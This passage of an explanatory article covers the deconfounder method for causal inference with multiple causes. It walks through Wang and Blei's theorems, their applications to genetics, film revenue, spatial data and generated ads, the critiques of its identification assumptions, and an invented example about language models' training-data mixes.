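A factor model can also be too flexible. In the extreme case, it can set z equal to the whole list of causes, which makes them trivially independent given z. Wang and Blei use this construction to show that a factor model always exists, but they say it doesn't help with causal inference. Only one mix would be possible at each value of z, leaving nothing to compare. Among models that pass the check, Wang and Blei recommend the one with the least capacity.

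### Why the substitute should contain the confounder

The method relies on the fact that a shared confounder makes the causes statistically dependent. Curation effort raises the amount of encyclopedic text and lowers the amount of forum text, so the two counts are negatively correlated across developers, regardless of how effort affects agreement. The researcher can therefore look for signs of effort in the counts without using the outcome.

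Suppose a factor model makes the counts independent given z, but some part of curation effort is missing from z. Among models with equal z, that missing part would still increase encyclopedic text and reduce forum text, and the two counts would be correlated. This contradicts the independence, so Wang and Blei conclude that z contains every shared confounder.

A single-cause confounder, such as ownership of a forum site, creates no such dependence, so the factor model can fit perfectly without it. With X for the recorded variables, Wang and Blei write their assumption that no such confounder is hidden as

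Aⱼ ⫫ Y(a) | X, for each cause j.

Full ignorability is a stronger condition because it requires the causes to be jointly independent of Y(a). They consider their assumption more plausible when there are many causes. For example, a famous director can draw on a circle of capable actors, and a data set with hundreds of actors probably includes several of them. If the data included only one of those actors, the director's fame would be a single-cause confounder.

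The substitute must also leave out mediators, the variables through which the causes affect the outcome. Training on forum text might give a model a chatty tone, which then makes it more agreeable. Adjusting for tone would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Wang and Blei argue that ẑ cannot capture a mediator because they compute it from the causes alone.

If all this holds, the causes are ignorable given z and X, and with overlap the adjustment formula gives the causal effect. The argument also requires the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), under which one unit's causes do not affect another unit's outcome and each cause has only one version. D'Amour and others have shown that these assumptions are not sufficient in general.

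The causes may also affect each other. If A₂ = A₁ + noise, a z that makes A₁ and A₂ independent must equal one of them, so overlap fails. If A₂ = |A₁| + noise, z = |A₁| works because A₁ can still be positive or negative at a given z. Wang and Blei recommend using the method only for causes that do not influence one another.

### Pinpointing and the three theorems

The formal results need one more assumption, pinpointing, which Wang and Blei call consistency of substitute confounders. It requires that, for some function f,

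p(zᵢ | aᵢ, θ) = δ_f(aᵢ)

where δ_f(aᵢ) is a distribution with all its probability on the single value f(aᵢ). In words, a unit's causes determine its z exactly. The substitute need not be on the same scale as the real confounder, since any one-to-one transformation of it serves equally well.

For probabilistic PCA, Wang and Blei cite a result that pinpointing holds in the limit as (n + m) log(nm)/(nm) goes to zero, where n is the number of units and m the number of causes. Collecting more units is not enough, because with the number of causes fixed at five, the expression eventually grows as n increases. In the invented example, the standard deviation of z given the counts is 0.35 however many models the researcher collects. With 500 domains and similar loadings, it would be about 0.04.

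Pinpointing conflicts with overlap because, if the complete mix determines z, that mix cannot occur at any other value of z. Three theorems avoid the conflict in different ways, but all assume SUTVA, pinpointing and no unobserved single-cause confounders.

Theorem 6 identifies the average effect of changing all the causes at once, E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a′)]. It has two further conditions:

- The substitute is a step function of the causes: it stays constant over whole regions of possible mixes and jumps only at the borders.
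- The outcome is separable, meaning that it is a function of the causes plus a function of z, with no interaction between them.

Suppose z takes only the values "high effort" and "low effort". Then z is constant among high-effort mixes, so differences in agreement between them reflect the mix. Under separability, the causes' contribution is the same at every level of effort, so the researcher can combine slopes from both regions and compare a high-effort mix with a low-effort one. Probabilistic PCA does not satisfy the step-function condition, because its ẑ changes with every change in the counts.

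Theorem 7 identifies the average effect of changing some of the causes while the others vary as they do in the population. For example, it could address how much ten times as much forum text would change agreement on average or, in the film data, how casting Meryl Streep and Sean Connery would affect revenue. The theorem replaces both conditions of Theorem 6 with overlap for the chosen causes. If z is a weighted sum of all m causes, any m − 1 of them can have overlap, because the remaining cause can vary to keep the sum equal to z.

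Theorem 8 identifies the average outcome that units that received the mix a would have had with a′ instead. It needs neither separability nor overlap, but both mixes must give the same substitute, f(a) = f(a′). If the substitute for a film captures its genre, a researcher can ask what a James Bond film would have earned with the cast of the Bourne films, since both are spy films, but not with the cast of *The Shawshank Redemption*, which belongs to a different genre.

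Wang and Blei say these results do not contradict D'Amour's, which concern the average potential outcome E[Y(a)] and rest on different assumptions. None of the three theorems identifies E[Y(a)] for an arbitrary mix.

### Smoking and medical expenses

Wang and Blei first tested the method on 9,708 people from a 1987 survey of medical spending in the United States. The causes were each person's real marital status and total exposure to smoking. The hidden confounder was the age at which the person last smoked. They simulated the medical expenses from a linear formula with random coefficients, so they knew the true effects.

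A linear factor model failed the predictive check with a score of 0.03, while a quadratic one passed with 0.12. The table gives the errors in the two estimated effects, multiplied by 100. In the factor-model rows, the estimates are adjusted for the reconstructed causes.

| Adjustment | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.19 | 0.28 | 24.48 |
| The real confounder | 5.06 | 0.07 | 5.14 |
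| Linear factor model (failed check) | 20.02 | 4.77 | 24.80 |
| Quadratic, one hidden variable | 11.55 | 5.95 | 17.51 |
| Quadratic, three hidden variables | 13.62 | 8.91 | 22.53 |

The best version removed about half of the squared bias but added variance, which offset part of the gain. With three hidden variables, the model still passed its check, but the total error was only slightly lower than with no adjustment.

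Another version of the experiment added a third cause that depended directly on marital status. In theory no valid substitute exists in that case, but linear and quadratic factor models both passed the check, with scores of 0.28 and 0.20. The best total error was 41.80, almost the same as the 41.90 with no adjustment. The check did not detect the problem, but the high variance of the estimates was a warning sign.

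### Ancestry and genes

The method has a forerunner in genetics. Genome-wide association studies look for links between a trait, such as height, and hundreds of thousands of single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), which are places in the genome where people commonly differ. Ancestry is a shared confounder because it affects the frequencies of many SNPs and can correlate with differences in diet or environment that affect the trait.

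In 2006 Price and colleagues proposed a correction based on principal components. They computed the main patterns of variation in the SNPs, subtracted from each SNP the part these patterns predict, and related the trait to what was left. For the invented models, this would mean replacing the counts with the differences in the last column of the table. Wang and Blei regard the procedure as an instance of the deconfounder, equivalent to adjusting for the reconstructed causes. They say the same of linear mixed models, another standard tool in genetics, which measure how similar people's genomes are and correspond to a PCA with one hidden variable.

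The approach suits genetics because a person's genes are in place before the trait develops, and because ancestry affects so many SNPs that researchers can estimate it precisely from the data.

For their own study, Wang and Blei simulated genomes of 100,000 SNPs for 1,000 to 5,000 people in 11 ways, with 100 data sets for each. Only 1 per cent of the SNPs affected the trait, and the hidden confounder was which of three ancestry-based groups a person belonged to. In the strong-signal setting, SNPs and group each accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in the trait. In the weak-signal setting, SNPs accounted for 10 per cent and group for 20 per cent. The table shows typical errors in the estimated effects (root mean squared error, multiplied by 100) for three of the simulations with a continuous trait.

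| Simulation | No adjustment | Probabilistic PCA | Deep exponential family | Real confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate populations, strong signal | 49.66 | 46.05 | 41.05 | 40.27 |
| Populations spread over space, strong signal | 47.47 | 47.61 | 46.95 | 44.22 |
| Separate populations, weak signal | 6.55 | 6.52 | 6.47 | 6.54 |

When populations were separate and the signal was strong, the deep model did nearly as well as a regression that included the hidden group. It helped much less when ancestry varied over space. The factor models also fitted the SNPs less well in that simulation, with predictive scores between 0.08 and 0.10 for all but a Gaussian mixture model, which scored 0.01. The mixture model scored close to zero throughout and sometimes made the estimates worse than no adjustment, so low scores on the check were a useful warning here.

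When the signal was weak, the deep model had a slightly lower error than the regression that used the real confounder. Removing the group's influence cannot fully explain this, so the substitute may also have changed how the penalised regression divided the estimated effects among correlated SNPs.

Wang and Blei also hid a growing share of the SNPs from the method. The more SNPs they hid, the smaller the method's advantage over no adjustment became. Their theory predicts this, because a confounder that affects many causes becomes a single-cause confounder if the data include only one of them.

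### Film casts and revenue

The film data covered 2,828 films and the 901 actors who appeared in at least five of them. The outcome was the logarithm of revenue. Probabilistic PCA, Poisson factorization (a factor model for counts), and a deep exponential family all passed the predictive check, with scores of 0.12 to 0.15.

Nobody knows an actor's true effect on revenue, so Wang and Blei tested predictions on unusual films. They reasoned that a causal model should still predict well when the mix of casts changes, while a purely predictive one may not. On films in languages other than English, the average log-likelihood (higher is better) was −2.5 with no adjustment, −2.1 with recorded covariates and −1.5 with a deconfounder using Poisson factorization. On films other than comedies, dramas and action films, the figures were −2.1, −1.9 and −1.2. On randomly selected films, the deconfounder did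 slightly worse than no adjustment, at −1.2 against −1.1.

The adjustment also changed which actors received credit. Arnold Schwarzenegger, Robert De Niro and Brad Pitt dropped out of the top 25, while Owen Wilson and Cate Blanchett entered it. The estimates that fell most included those for the casts of the *X-Men*, *Avengers* and *Ocean's* films. This makes sense if being part of a series is a confounder, since sequels bring back the same actors and studios make them when they expect a profit. But a plausible ranking is weak evidence that the adjustment worked, and better prediction of unusual films can have other causes, such as less overfitting. A later re-analysis disputes how much the substitute contributed.

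### Neighbouring places as multiple causes

The deconfounder needs several causes per unit, but they can be of the same kind. In *Spatial Deconfounder*, Khot, Oprescu and colleagues (2026) study cases with a single cause, such as air pollution, in many places. Pollution in one map cell can affect health in the next, which violates SUTVA. They treat the pollution levels in a cell and its neighbours as that cell's causes. Humidity varies smoothly over the map and influences all these pollution levels, so their joint pattern carries information about it.

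The factor model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. One infers z from the exposures and recorded covariates of a cell and its neighbours, and the other predicts the cell's exposure from z and the covariates. A further term favours values of z that change smoothly across the map. Another model then estimates the direct effect of a cell's own exposure and the spillover from its neighbours.

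Khot and colleagues tested this on real environmental data with simulated outcomes, after hiding an important covariate. When they hid ammonium and estimated the effect of sulfate on fine-particle pollution, the error was 0.02 for the direct effect and 0.32 for spillover, compared with 0.04 and 0.36 for the best competing methods. The results were more mixed when the neighbours' covariates were also confounders. With organic carbon hidden, the better of two versions had errors of 0.06 for the direct effect and 0.07 for spillover, while a similar neural network without a substitute had 0.07 and 0.05.

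Like Theorem 6, the identification theorem assumes pinpointing, a step-function substitute and a separable outcome. Khot and colleagues acknowledge that different substitutes may fit the same exposures. They argue that smoothness over space makes it more plausible, but not certain, that the method recovers a valid one.

### Marketing labels in generated advertisements

*Causal Value Attribution of Marketing Labels in LLM-Generated Ads* (You, Jiang and Zheng, October 2026) applies the method to text from a language model, though not to the model's training data. The study covers 29,177 posts advertising make-up on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Marketers at an agency chose labels for each post from a list of 72, such as "long-wear" or "oil control", and a language model wrote the text from them. The labels are the causes, and the outcome is how many likes, comments and saves a post received.

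A large campaign budget can influence many labels and increase engagement. You et al. infer such shared confounders with a version of probabilistic PCA for yes-or-no causes. They add the inferred confounders to a larger neural model, which also uses the language model's internal representation of each text.

They do not assume that single-cause confounders are absent. A cartoon character's sudden popularity, for example, might lead marketers to choose the "co-branded" label and also attract readers. For M shared factors, n posts and K labels, their theorem states that with high probability

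‖β̂ − β‖ ≤ A₀(1 + √(M/n + M/K))

where β̂ and β are the estimated and true effects of the labels and A₀ is a constant that depends on the model. The square root shrinks with more posts and labels, but the 1 remains, so the bound never reaches zero. The theorem also assumes that shared confounders matter more than single-cause ones in explaining how the labels vary together.

In a field experiment, label combinations that the system recommended increased total engagement by 32.7 per cent over control combinations. Their results did not differ statistically significantly from those of combinations chosen by human experts. The experiment is good evidence that the recommendations work, but it tested the system as a whole, so it cannot isolate the substitute confounder's contribution or confirm the estimated effect of any single label.

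## When the observed data cannot settle the effect

None of Wang and Blei's three theorems gives the average outcome for an arbitrary mix of causes, E[Y(a)], which the adjustment formula is meant to deliver. D'Amour explained this gap with two counterexamples and an impossibility theorem. He accepts the deconfounder's main premise, that a hidden variable U accounts for all the confounding and makes the causes independent of each other. In his linear example, the researcher can fit a factor model to the causes but cannot tell which of many equivalent versions is true. In his binary example, she knows the true factor model exactly. The data do not determine the effect in either example.

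### Effects of opposite sign from the same data

The linear example has normally distributed noise:

aⱼ = θⱼU + εⱼ

Y = Σⱼ βⱼaⱼ + γU + ε_Y

Here θⱼ is the loading of cause j, βⱼ is its effect on the outcome, and γ is the direct influence of U on the outcome. Because every variable is normal, the variances and covariances of the causes and the outcome contain all the information in the data. With three or more causes, they give more equations than unknowns, but this does not guarantee a unique solution.

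But U has no natural unit. If she multiplies every loading by c and divides the standard deviation of U by c, the causes keep exactly the same distribution. If γ stays the same, U now contributes a different amount to the covariance between causes and outcome, and a change in the effects can make up the difference:

βⱼ(c) = βⱼ + kⱼ γσ_U² (1 − 1/c)

where σ_U² is the original variance of U and kⱼ depends only on the loadings and the covariances of the causes. After a matching change in the outcome's noise, the new version produces the same data as the old one. Any c will do as long as the variance of that noise stays positive. D'Amour calls the set of indistinguishable versions the ignorance region. In his numerical illustration, it includes effects with the wrong sign and effects nearly twice as large as the true ones.

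Probabilistic PCA fixes the unit by setting the standard deviation of the hidden variable to 1, but this leaves γ undetermined, because we cannot tell from the domain counts how much one standard deviation of curation effort changes agreement. In the invented example with five domains, γ is −10. The table gives the true effects on the agreement rate, in percentage points, and places them between two false alternatives that fit the same data.

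| Effect of ten times as much text | γ = 0 | γ = −10 (true) | γ = −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | 4.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Encyclopedias | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Code | −1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Books | −1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Academic papers | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

For the model whose substitute came to ẑ = 1 in the earlier calculation, all three columns predict an agreement rate 13 points below average, and their predictions are also equal for every other mix. Only the outcome's noise limits γ and the effect. Suppose the agreement rate has a standard deviation of 10 points among models with identical domain counts. Curation effort can explain at most all of that variation, so γ must lie between about −28 and 28, and the effect of forum text between −2.6 and 11.6 points.

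D'Amour extends the linear example to any number of causes, m. He scales each loading and each effect by 1/√m so that the variance of the outcome stays stable as m grows. The ignorance region then keeps its size relative to the true effects, even with infinitely many causes.

This result depends on the shrinking loadings, which keep the total information about U constant. If 500 domains had loadings like those of the original five, the range for forum text would narrow to about 1.3 to 2.8 points. The researcher still would not know γ, so she could not predict the effect of every developer changing the whole mix the way more careful curation does.

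### A known confounder with an unknown link to the outcome

In the binary example, the causes, the outcome and U each take the value 0 or 1. Each cause is present with one probability if U = 1 and with another if U = 0. With three or more causes, a theorem by Joseph Kruskal guarantees that only one such factor model fits, apart from swapping the labels of U. The researcher can therefore learn P(U = 1) and, for every mix a, P(U = 1 | a).

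The adjustment formula also requires P(Y = 1 | U, a), the rate of agreement at each level of U. For a given mix, the joint distribution of U and Y is a table with four cells. The data fix its row and column totals, which leaves one cell free. Let π = P(U = 1), q = P(U = 1 | a), r = P(Y = 1 | a), and let p be the free cell, P(U = 1, Y = 1 | a). Then

P(Y = 1 | do(a)) = (1 − π)(r − p)/(1 − q) + πp/q

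and p can take any value from max(0, q + r − 1) to min(q, r).

Suppose U = 1 means high curation effort and 30 per cent of all developers make that effort. The researcher tests 100 models with the same mix on one false claim, and 50 agree with it. She knows that 80 of the 100 come from high-effort developers, but not how many of the 50 do. Perhaps all 20 low-effort models agree, along with 30 of the 80 high-effort ones. The agreement rates are then 100 per cent for low effort and 37.5 per cent for high effort, and the formula gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.375 = 0.81. Or perhaps none of the low-effort models agree and 50 of the high-effort ones do, which gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.625 = 0.19. If every developer used this mix, the share of models that agree could be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent.

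The range depends on how much the mix reveals about U. The table below keeps P(U = 1) = 0.3, as in D'Amour's example, and P(Y = 1 | a) = 0.5.

| P(U = 1 given the mix) | Lowest P(Y = 1 given do(a)) | Highest P(Y = 1 given do(a)) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Almost 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

When the mix almost rules out U = 1, the data do not show how high-effort models would behave if trained on it. These models make up 30 per cent of the population and their rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the range is 0.3 wide. When the mix almost implies U = 1, the unknown group is the other 70 per cent. The effect is certain only in the third row, where the mix is unrelated to effort and there is no confounding to remove.

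Collecting more models does not narrow these ranges. Wang (2020), in *Multiple Causal Inference with Bayesian Factor Models*, distinguishes such intervals from confidence intervals, which often shrink toward zero width as the data grow. In an illustration from her film data, the observed revenues might imply only that a cast of Brad Pitt and Oprah Winfrey would earn between $3 million and $1.3 billion.

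### Measuring the confounder and testing its causes

D'Amour's Theorem 1 generalises the binary example. Suppose U accounts for all the confounding, and the researcher knows the joint distribution of U and the causes but does not restrict how the outcome depends on them. Then either P(Y | do(A)) equals P(Y | A), so that confounding makes no difference, or the data do not identify P(Y | do(A)).

The proof considers how much the causes reveal about U. If they leave some doubt, the missing piece is the way U and Y vary together among units with the same mix. D'Amour isolates it as a ratio called a copula density:

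c(Y, U | A) = P(Y, U | A) / [P(Y | A) P(U | A)]

If U and Y are independent given the mix, the ratio equals 1 everywhere and P(Y | do(A)) = P(Y | A). The data can never rule out this case. So whenever confounding makes a difference, the data fit both the true explanation and one in which the raw comparison is already correct.

If the causes determine U exactly, this ambiguity disappears but overlap fails. Imagine thousands of yes-or-no features of the training data, each present in 80 per cent of high-effort projects and 20 per cent of low-effort ones. The share of features present in a project would reveal its developer's effort almost perfectly. But no low-effort project would have a high-effort mix, so the adjustment formula would require the behaviour of models that do not exist. D'Amour (2019) argues in *Comment: Reflections on the Deconfounder* that the causes cannot serve both as measurements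 of the confounder and as the treatments under study.

An estimation method still returns a number in this situation, and D'Amour ran an experiment to see what determines it. He drew 15,000 data points from the binary example with six causes and used maximum likelihood to estimate P(Y = 1 | do(a)) for a mix with five of the six present. He added a weak penalty on the log odds ratio between U and Y, which measures how strongly the two are associated among units with that mix. By changing the value the penalty pulled this ratio towards, he could move the estimate to any point in the ignorance region. He then added two proxies, which are extra variables that reflect U but are not directly connected to the causes or the outcome. With the proxies, the penalty had a negligible effect, although the estimates still varied considerably over 20 simulations.

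Penalties of this kind are routine in machine learning, and with so much data the penalty would hardly matter if the effect were identified. When the data do not identify the effect, D'Amour expects flexible models to behave unpredictably, especially if they have tuning parameters or train by a random procedure. Error bars do not guard against this, because if a model's assumed form identifies the effect, the Bayesian posterior concentrates around one value as the sample grows, even though, as D'Amour points out, other models fit the data equally well and would lead to different values.

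### The dispute over the assumptions

In *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, Imai and Jiang (2019) found a gap in the formal condition meant to exclude hidden single-cause confounders. Suppose one hidden factor affects only forum text and agreement, another only books and agreement, and a third only code and agreement. A researcher can combine them into one variable, Z = (Z₁, Z₂, Z₃), which formally qualifies as a shared confounder. Imai and Jiang conclude that she cannot distinguish single-cause confounders from shared ones without knowing how the hidden variables act.

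In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, Wang and Blei (2020) adopted a repair that Imai and Jiang had suggested. They define a multi-cause separator as the smallest variable that makes all the causes independent, meaning that it carries no more information than this requires, and they require it to leave some randomness in every cause. Their new assumption is that some separator, together with the recorded variables, makes the causes jointly ignorable. This correctly excludes the bundle, because the three causes are already independent, so the smallest separator is empty and adjusting for it removes none of the confounding. The repair makes the assumption precise, but researchers still cannot test it.

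Imai and Jiang also object that Wang and Blei treat the substitute as the true confounder. The substitute is a function of the causes, but the true confounder can vary among units with the same causes. Overlap therefore fails for the substitute, even if it holds for the true confounder.

Wang and Blei's answer is pinpointing, the condition that the causes determine the separator exactly. Under this condition, the substitute and the confounder coincide, and the confounder is, in their words, "effectively observed". They concede that pinpointing violates overlap for the whole set of causes. Faced with D'Amour's dilemma, they give up overlap to know the confounder.

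#### Independence from the potential outcomes

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, disputed the central inference from a good factor model to ignorability. A good factor model shows that the causes are independent of each other given z, but ignorability requires them to be independent of the potential outcomes given z, which no distribution of observed data can rule out.

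Ogburn and colleagues give an example in which a confounder splits into two parts. Suppose that among developers with equal z, curation effort still varies evenly between 0 and 1. Effort is then the sum of two independent parts, one that is either 0 or 0.5 and one that varies between 0 and 0.5. If the amount of forum text depends only on the first part and the amount of encyclopedic text only on the second, the two counts are independent given z, but both parts of effort can affect agreement. Ogburn and colleagues call the example pathological, but they expect failures of this kind to be the rule.

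They also doubt that z excludes mediators. A variable affected by only one cause, such as a chatty tone that comes from forum text, creates no dependence between the causes, so checking for such dependence would not reveal that z contains it. They are not reassured by Wang and Blei's argument that z comes from the causes alone, because a function of the causes is downstream of the causes.

In a reply of the same year, Wang and Blei appeal to pinpointing again. If part of z depended on the forum count alone, the other counts would provide no information about that part once the rest of z was known, so the forum count would have to determine it by itself. A single count with normal noise cannot do that, although hundreds of counts can together determine a value they share. Wang and Blei conclude that a pinpointed substitute cannot contain a single-cause mediator or split a shared confounder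 into single-cause parts.

#### Two causes that reveal more together

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, offered a simpler case. Let A₁ and A₂ be two causes, each 0 or 1, and let W be the potential outcome under some fixed mix. Four combinations are equally common:

| A₁ | A₂ | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
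| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Knowing either A₁ or A₂ alone leaves the chance that W = 1 at one half, but knowing both reveals W. The causes are independent of each other, and each is independent of the potential outcome, but the pair is not. Adjusting for a coin toss Z, which qualifies as the hidden variable of a trivial factor model, changes none of this.

Wang and Blei reply that the causes do not determine the coin toss, so it is not a pinpointed substitute. In a second version of the example, the hidden variable makes the causes independent without making them jointly ignorable. Wang and Blei acknowledge in a footnote that this version satisfies their original condition on single-cause confounders, so the objection exposed a gap in that condition. The refined condition closes the gap by ruling this version out.

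In an April 2020 update, Ogburn and colleagues agreed that the new assumptions are enough for a factor model to control for confounding. They consider this unsurprising, since the assumptions include that the confounder follows a factor model which the causes pinpoint uniquely. They also argue that the revision undermines the theorems. If Z is exactly f(A), the expression E[Y | A = a, Z = z] is defined only when z = f(a). For any other z, it is like E[Y | A = 1, A² = 10]. No unit can meet both conditions, so no assumption about the shape of a regression can give the expression a value.

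They are right about that expression, and the point affects Theorem 6 most directly. The theorem's slopes within regions of constant z involve only combinations that occur. But comparing mixes from two regions also requires assuming that a mix would affect a high-effort project exactly as it affects a low-effort one, in combinations that never occur. Ogburn and colleagues had earlier judged the theorem largely correct because it makes the strong assumptions that the confounder only sorts units into clusters and that effects are the same in every cluster. The factor model does not supply grounds for these assumptions, but a researcher who has independent grounds for both can defend the comparison as an extrapolation.

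### Why a neural factor model does not help

Wang and Blei's revised argument requires a unique separator, which is harder to obtain with neural factor models. The standard example of these models is the variational autoencoder, whose conditional form Khot and colleagues used. Its encoder infers z from the causes, and its decoder generates the causes from z. The prior on z is usually a standard normal distribution.

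Suppose z has two coordinates. Rotating them by any angle gives new coordinates with the same standard normal distribution, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation generates the same causes. The data therefore cannot favour either version. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) proves more generally that models are unidentifiable if the assumed distribution of z does not depend on some further observed variable. The review *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) notes that for most models in unsupervised deep learning, nobody has proved that training can recover the original hidden variables.

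Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If two versions of z are one-to-one transformations of each other, they carry the same information, so an adjustment that allows any relation between z and the outcome gives the same answer with both. A linear regression on z can give different answers if the transformation is nonlinear. For example, if agreement falls linearly with effort but z is the cube of effort, a linear regression on z removes only part of the confounding. Keeping only some coordinates of z causes a similar problem, because a rotation changes what each coordinate contains.

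Other versions of z carry different information, and they can arise when the model has more unknowns than the data can determine. The joint distribution of two yes-or-no causes has three free numbers, but a factor model with one binary hidden variable needs five. One is the frequency of the hidden variable, and the other four are the probabilities of each cause at each value of that variable. Many different hidden variables therefore fit perfectly. With three causes, the distribution and the model both have seven free numbers, and Kruskal's theorem applies. A neural network has far more parameters and can represent almost any relation between z and the causes, so neither an excellent fit nor a good score on the predictive check shows that it has found the right z.

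Researchers can restore uniqueness by adding structure. According to *Learning multi-modal generative models with permutation-invariant encoders and tighter variational objectives* (2023), a model can become identifiable up to some remaining ambiguity if the distribution of z depends on an observed auxiliary variable and the decoder never maps two values of z to the same output. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) also describes auxiliary or conditioning information as a central remedy. For the 200 language models, release date might serve as the auxiliary variable if it changes the distribution of every component of z enough to tell the components apart.

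Some neural factor models have a unique solution even without an auxiliary variable. *Nonlinear Random Matrices and Applications to the Sum of Squares Hierarchy* (2023) reports that commonly used variational autoencoders are identifiable without one if z comes from a mixture of normal distributions and the decoder uses ReLU units, which make its output piecewise linear.

D'Amour's binary example starts with a unique factor model, yet the effect still cannot be determined. An identifiable autoencoder would answer the objection that many hidden variables fit the causes. But the researcher still would not know how the hidden variable relates to the outcome or, if the causes determine the hidden variable exactly, would not have overlap.

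These doubts persist in current work on neural deconfounders. *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (Faruque, Ravi and Wang, 2026) cites the objections of D'Amour and of Ogburn and colleagues in its discussion of methods such as Khot and colleagues' Spatial Deconfounder. It keeps the neural networks but bases identification on assumptions about proxies.

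### Answers that depend on the outcome model

Parametric assumptions, which fix the mathematical form of the relations in advance, can identify an effect where the causes and a factor model alone cannot. Imai and Jiang give an example with three yes-or-no causes, a yes-or-no confounder Z, and an additive outcome:

E[Y(a) | Z] = β₀ + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + β₃a₃ + σZ

Here σ is the unknown strength of the confounder. The data identify all three effects if E[Z | a₁, a₂, a₃] is not a linear function of the causes.

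Suppose P(Z = 1) = 0.3 and each cause is present with probability 0.8 if Z = 1 and 0.2 if Z = 0. With none, one, two or three causes present, the probability that Z = 1 is about 1, 10, 63 and 96 per cent, so it rises by a different amount with each additional cause. Under the additive formula, each cause adds the same amount to the average outcome however many others are present. Any such unevenness in the average outcome must therefore come from Z, and we can work out σ from its size. In D'Amour's linear example, the expected value of U is a straight-line function of the causes, so there is no such unevenness to use.

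The method therefore attributes every bend of that shape to the confounder. If books and encyclopedias reduce agreement only when a model has trained on both, the outcome bends for a reason unrelated to curation effort, and the regression corrects for confounding that isn't there. No amount of data on the same variables would expose the mistake, because a model with an interaction and a model with a confounder can fit the data equally well. D'Amour warns that a researcher who relies on parametric identification must believe that her formula is true even of outcomes nobody observes, not just that it describes the data well. He recommends sensitivity analysis, which involves changing the assumptions that can't be checked against the data and reporting how far the estimate moves.

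Geneticists have some of the prior knowledge that this requires. Ogburn and colleagues expect substitute confounders to work where the same grouping, such as family or ancestry, shapes every cause and the outcome. They attribute such successes to this shared structure and regard the independence of the causes as a by-product. Language models might be grouped similarly by developer, but a researcher would have to show that a model's group affects agreement in the same way as it affects the data mix, or at least through the same structure.

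### Narrower questions

The other option is to ask a question that doesn't depend on the missing combinations. Imai and Jiang propose comparing distributions of causes instead of fixed mixes. For instance, a researcher could compare the revenue of films with typical action casts to that of films with typical science-fiction casts. She can choose distributions that include only combinations found in the data. For language models, she might compare two realistic distributions of data mixes instead of asking what would happen if every developer used the same exact mix.

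Wang and Blei's Theorems 7 and 8 are also restricted in this way, and D'Amour considers them the more promising part of the theory. Theorem 7 concerns a few chosen causes, and its overlap condition implies that the remaining causes determine z by themselves. D'Amour rewrites the result as

P(Y(a₁, …, aₖ)) = E[P(Y | A₁ = a₁, …, Aₖ = aₖ, Aₖ₊₁, …, Aₘ)]

where the average runs over the remaining causes as they vary in the population. To study forum text, the researcher would compare models that have different amounts of it but the same amounts of everything else, and then average the results. She would need enough domains to reveal curation effort without the forum count, and forum text would still have to vary among developers who agree on all the rest.

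For Theorem 8, which compares mixes with the same substitute value, the result becomes

P(Y(a′) | A = a) = P(Y | A = a′), whenever ẑ(a) = ẑ(a′)

If the models trained on mix a had been trained on a′ instead, they would have behaved, on average, like the models that were trained on a′, because both groups have the same confounder value. This rule also compares observed groups directly, without any adjustment.

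Neither right-hand side contains z. D'Amour concludes that the factor model is not essential for calculating these effects and is more interesting as a way to check whether the comparison is free of confounding. If there are no single-cause confounders and the causal graph has the assumed form, finding a function of the causes that makes them independent of each other would justify the comparison.

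Unlike a point estimate, such a check can also show that the researcher should not proceed. But the check passes whenever it detects no remaining dependence, and tests of conditional independence often have little power. With 200 models and many domains, a test could easily miss the dependence that a confounder leaves behind.

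## What the substitute adds to an ordinary regression

Wang and Blei compare the deconfounder with an ordinary regression, which relates the outcome to all the causes but includes no substitute confounder, so it makes no attempt to deal with confounding. Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020) prove in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models to adjust for multiple cause confounding* that an ordinary regression works as well as the deconfounder under the assumptions that make the deconfounder work. They kept this result in the journal version (2023) and added that neither method consistently beats the other in practice.

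The substitute is a function of the causes, ẑ = f(A). Anyone who knows a model's domain counts can calculate its ẑ, so being told ẑ as well adds no information:

E[Y | A, f(A)] = E[Y | A]

A sufficiently flexible ordinary regression estimates the right-hand side, so adding the substitute ẑ can change the estimated effects only by changing how the regression divides the same prediction between the causes and ẑ.

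If the factor model is linear, the data do not determine this division. In the invented example with five domains, the columns for γ = −10 and γ = 0 in the earlier table of effects fit the same data. An ordinary regression has no ẑ, so it returns the γ = 0 column, which gives 4.5 points for forum text and −2.5 for encyclopedias.

### The size of the error

For a linear model with normal noise and one confounder of standard deviation 1, the general formula that Grimmer and colleagues derive reduces to

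error in β̂ⱼ = θⱼγ / (σ² + Σₖ θₖ²)

in large samples. For forum text this is (−1)(−10)/(0.5 + 3.5) = 2.5 points, the difference between 4.5 and the true effect of 2. If all m causes have the same loading t, the noise variance is s and the confounder's effect is g, the error in each single effect is

t g / (s + m t²)

The table gives this formula's values for t = s = g = 1. The last column is the error in the estimated effect of raising every cause by one unit, which equals m/(1 + m).

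| Number of causes | Error in each single effect | Error in the effect of raising all causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

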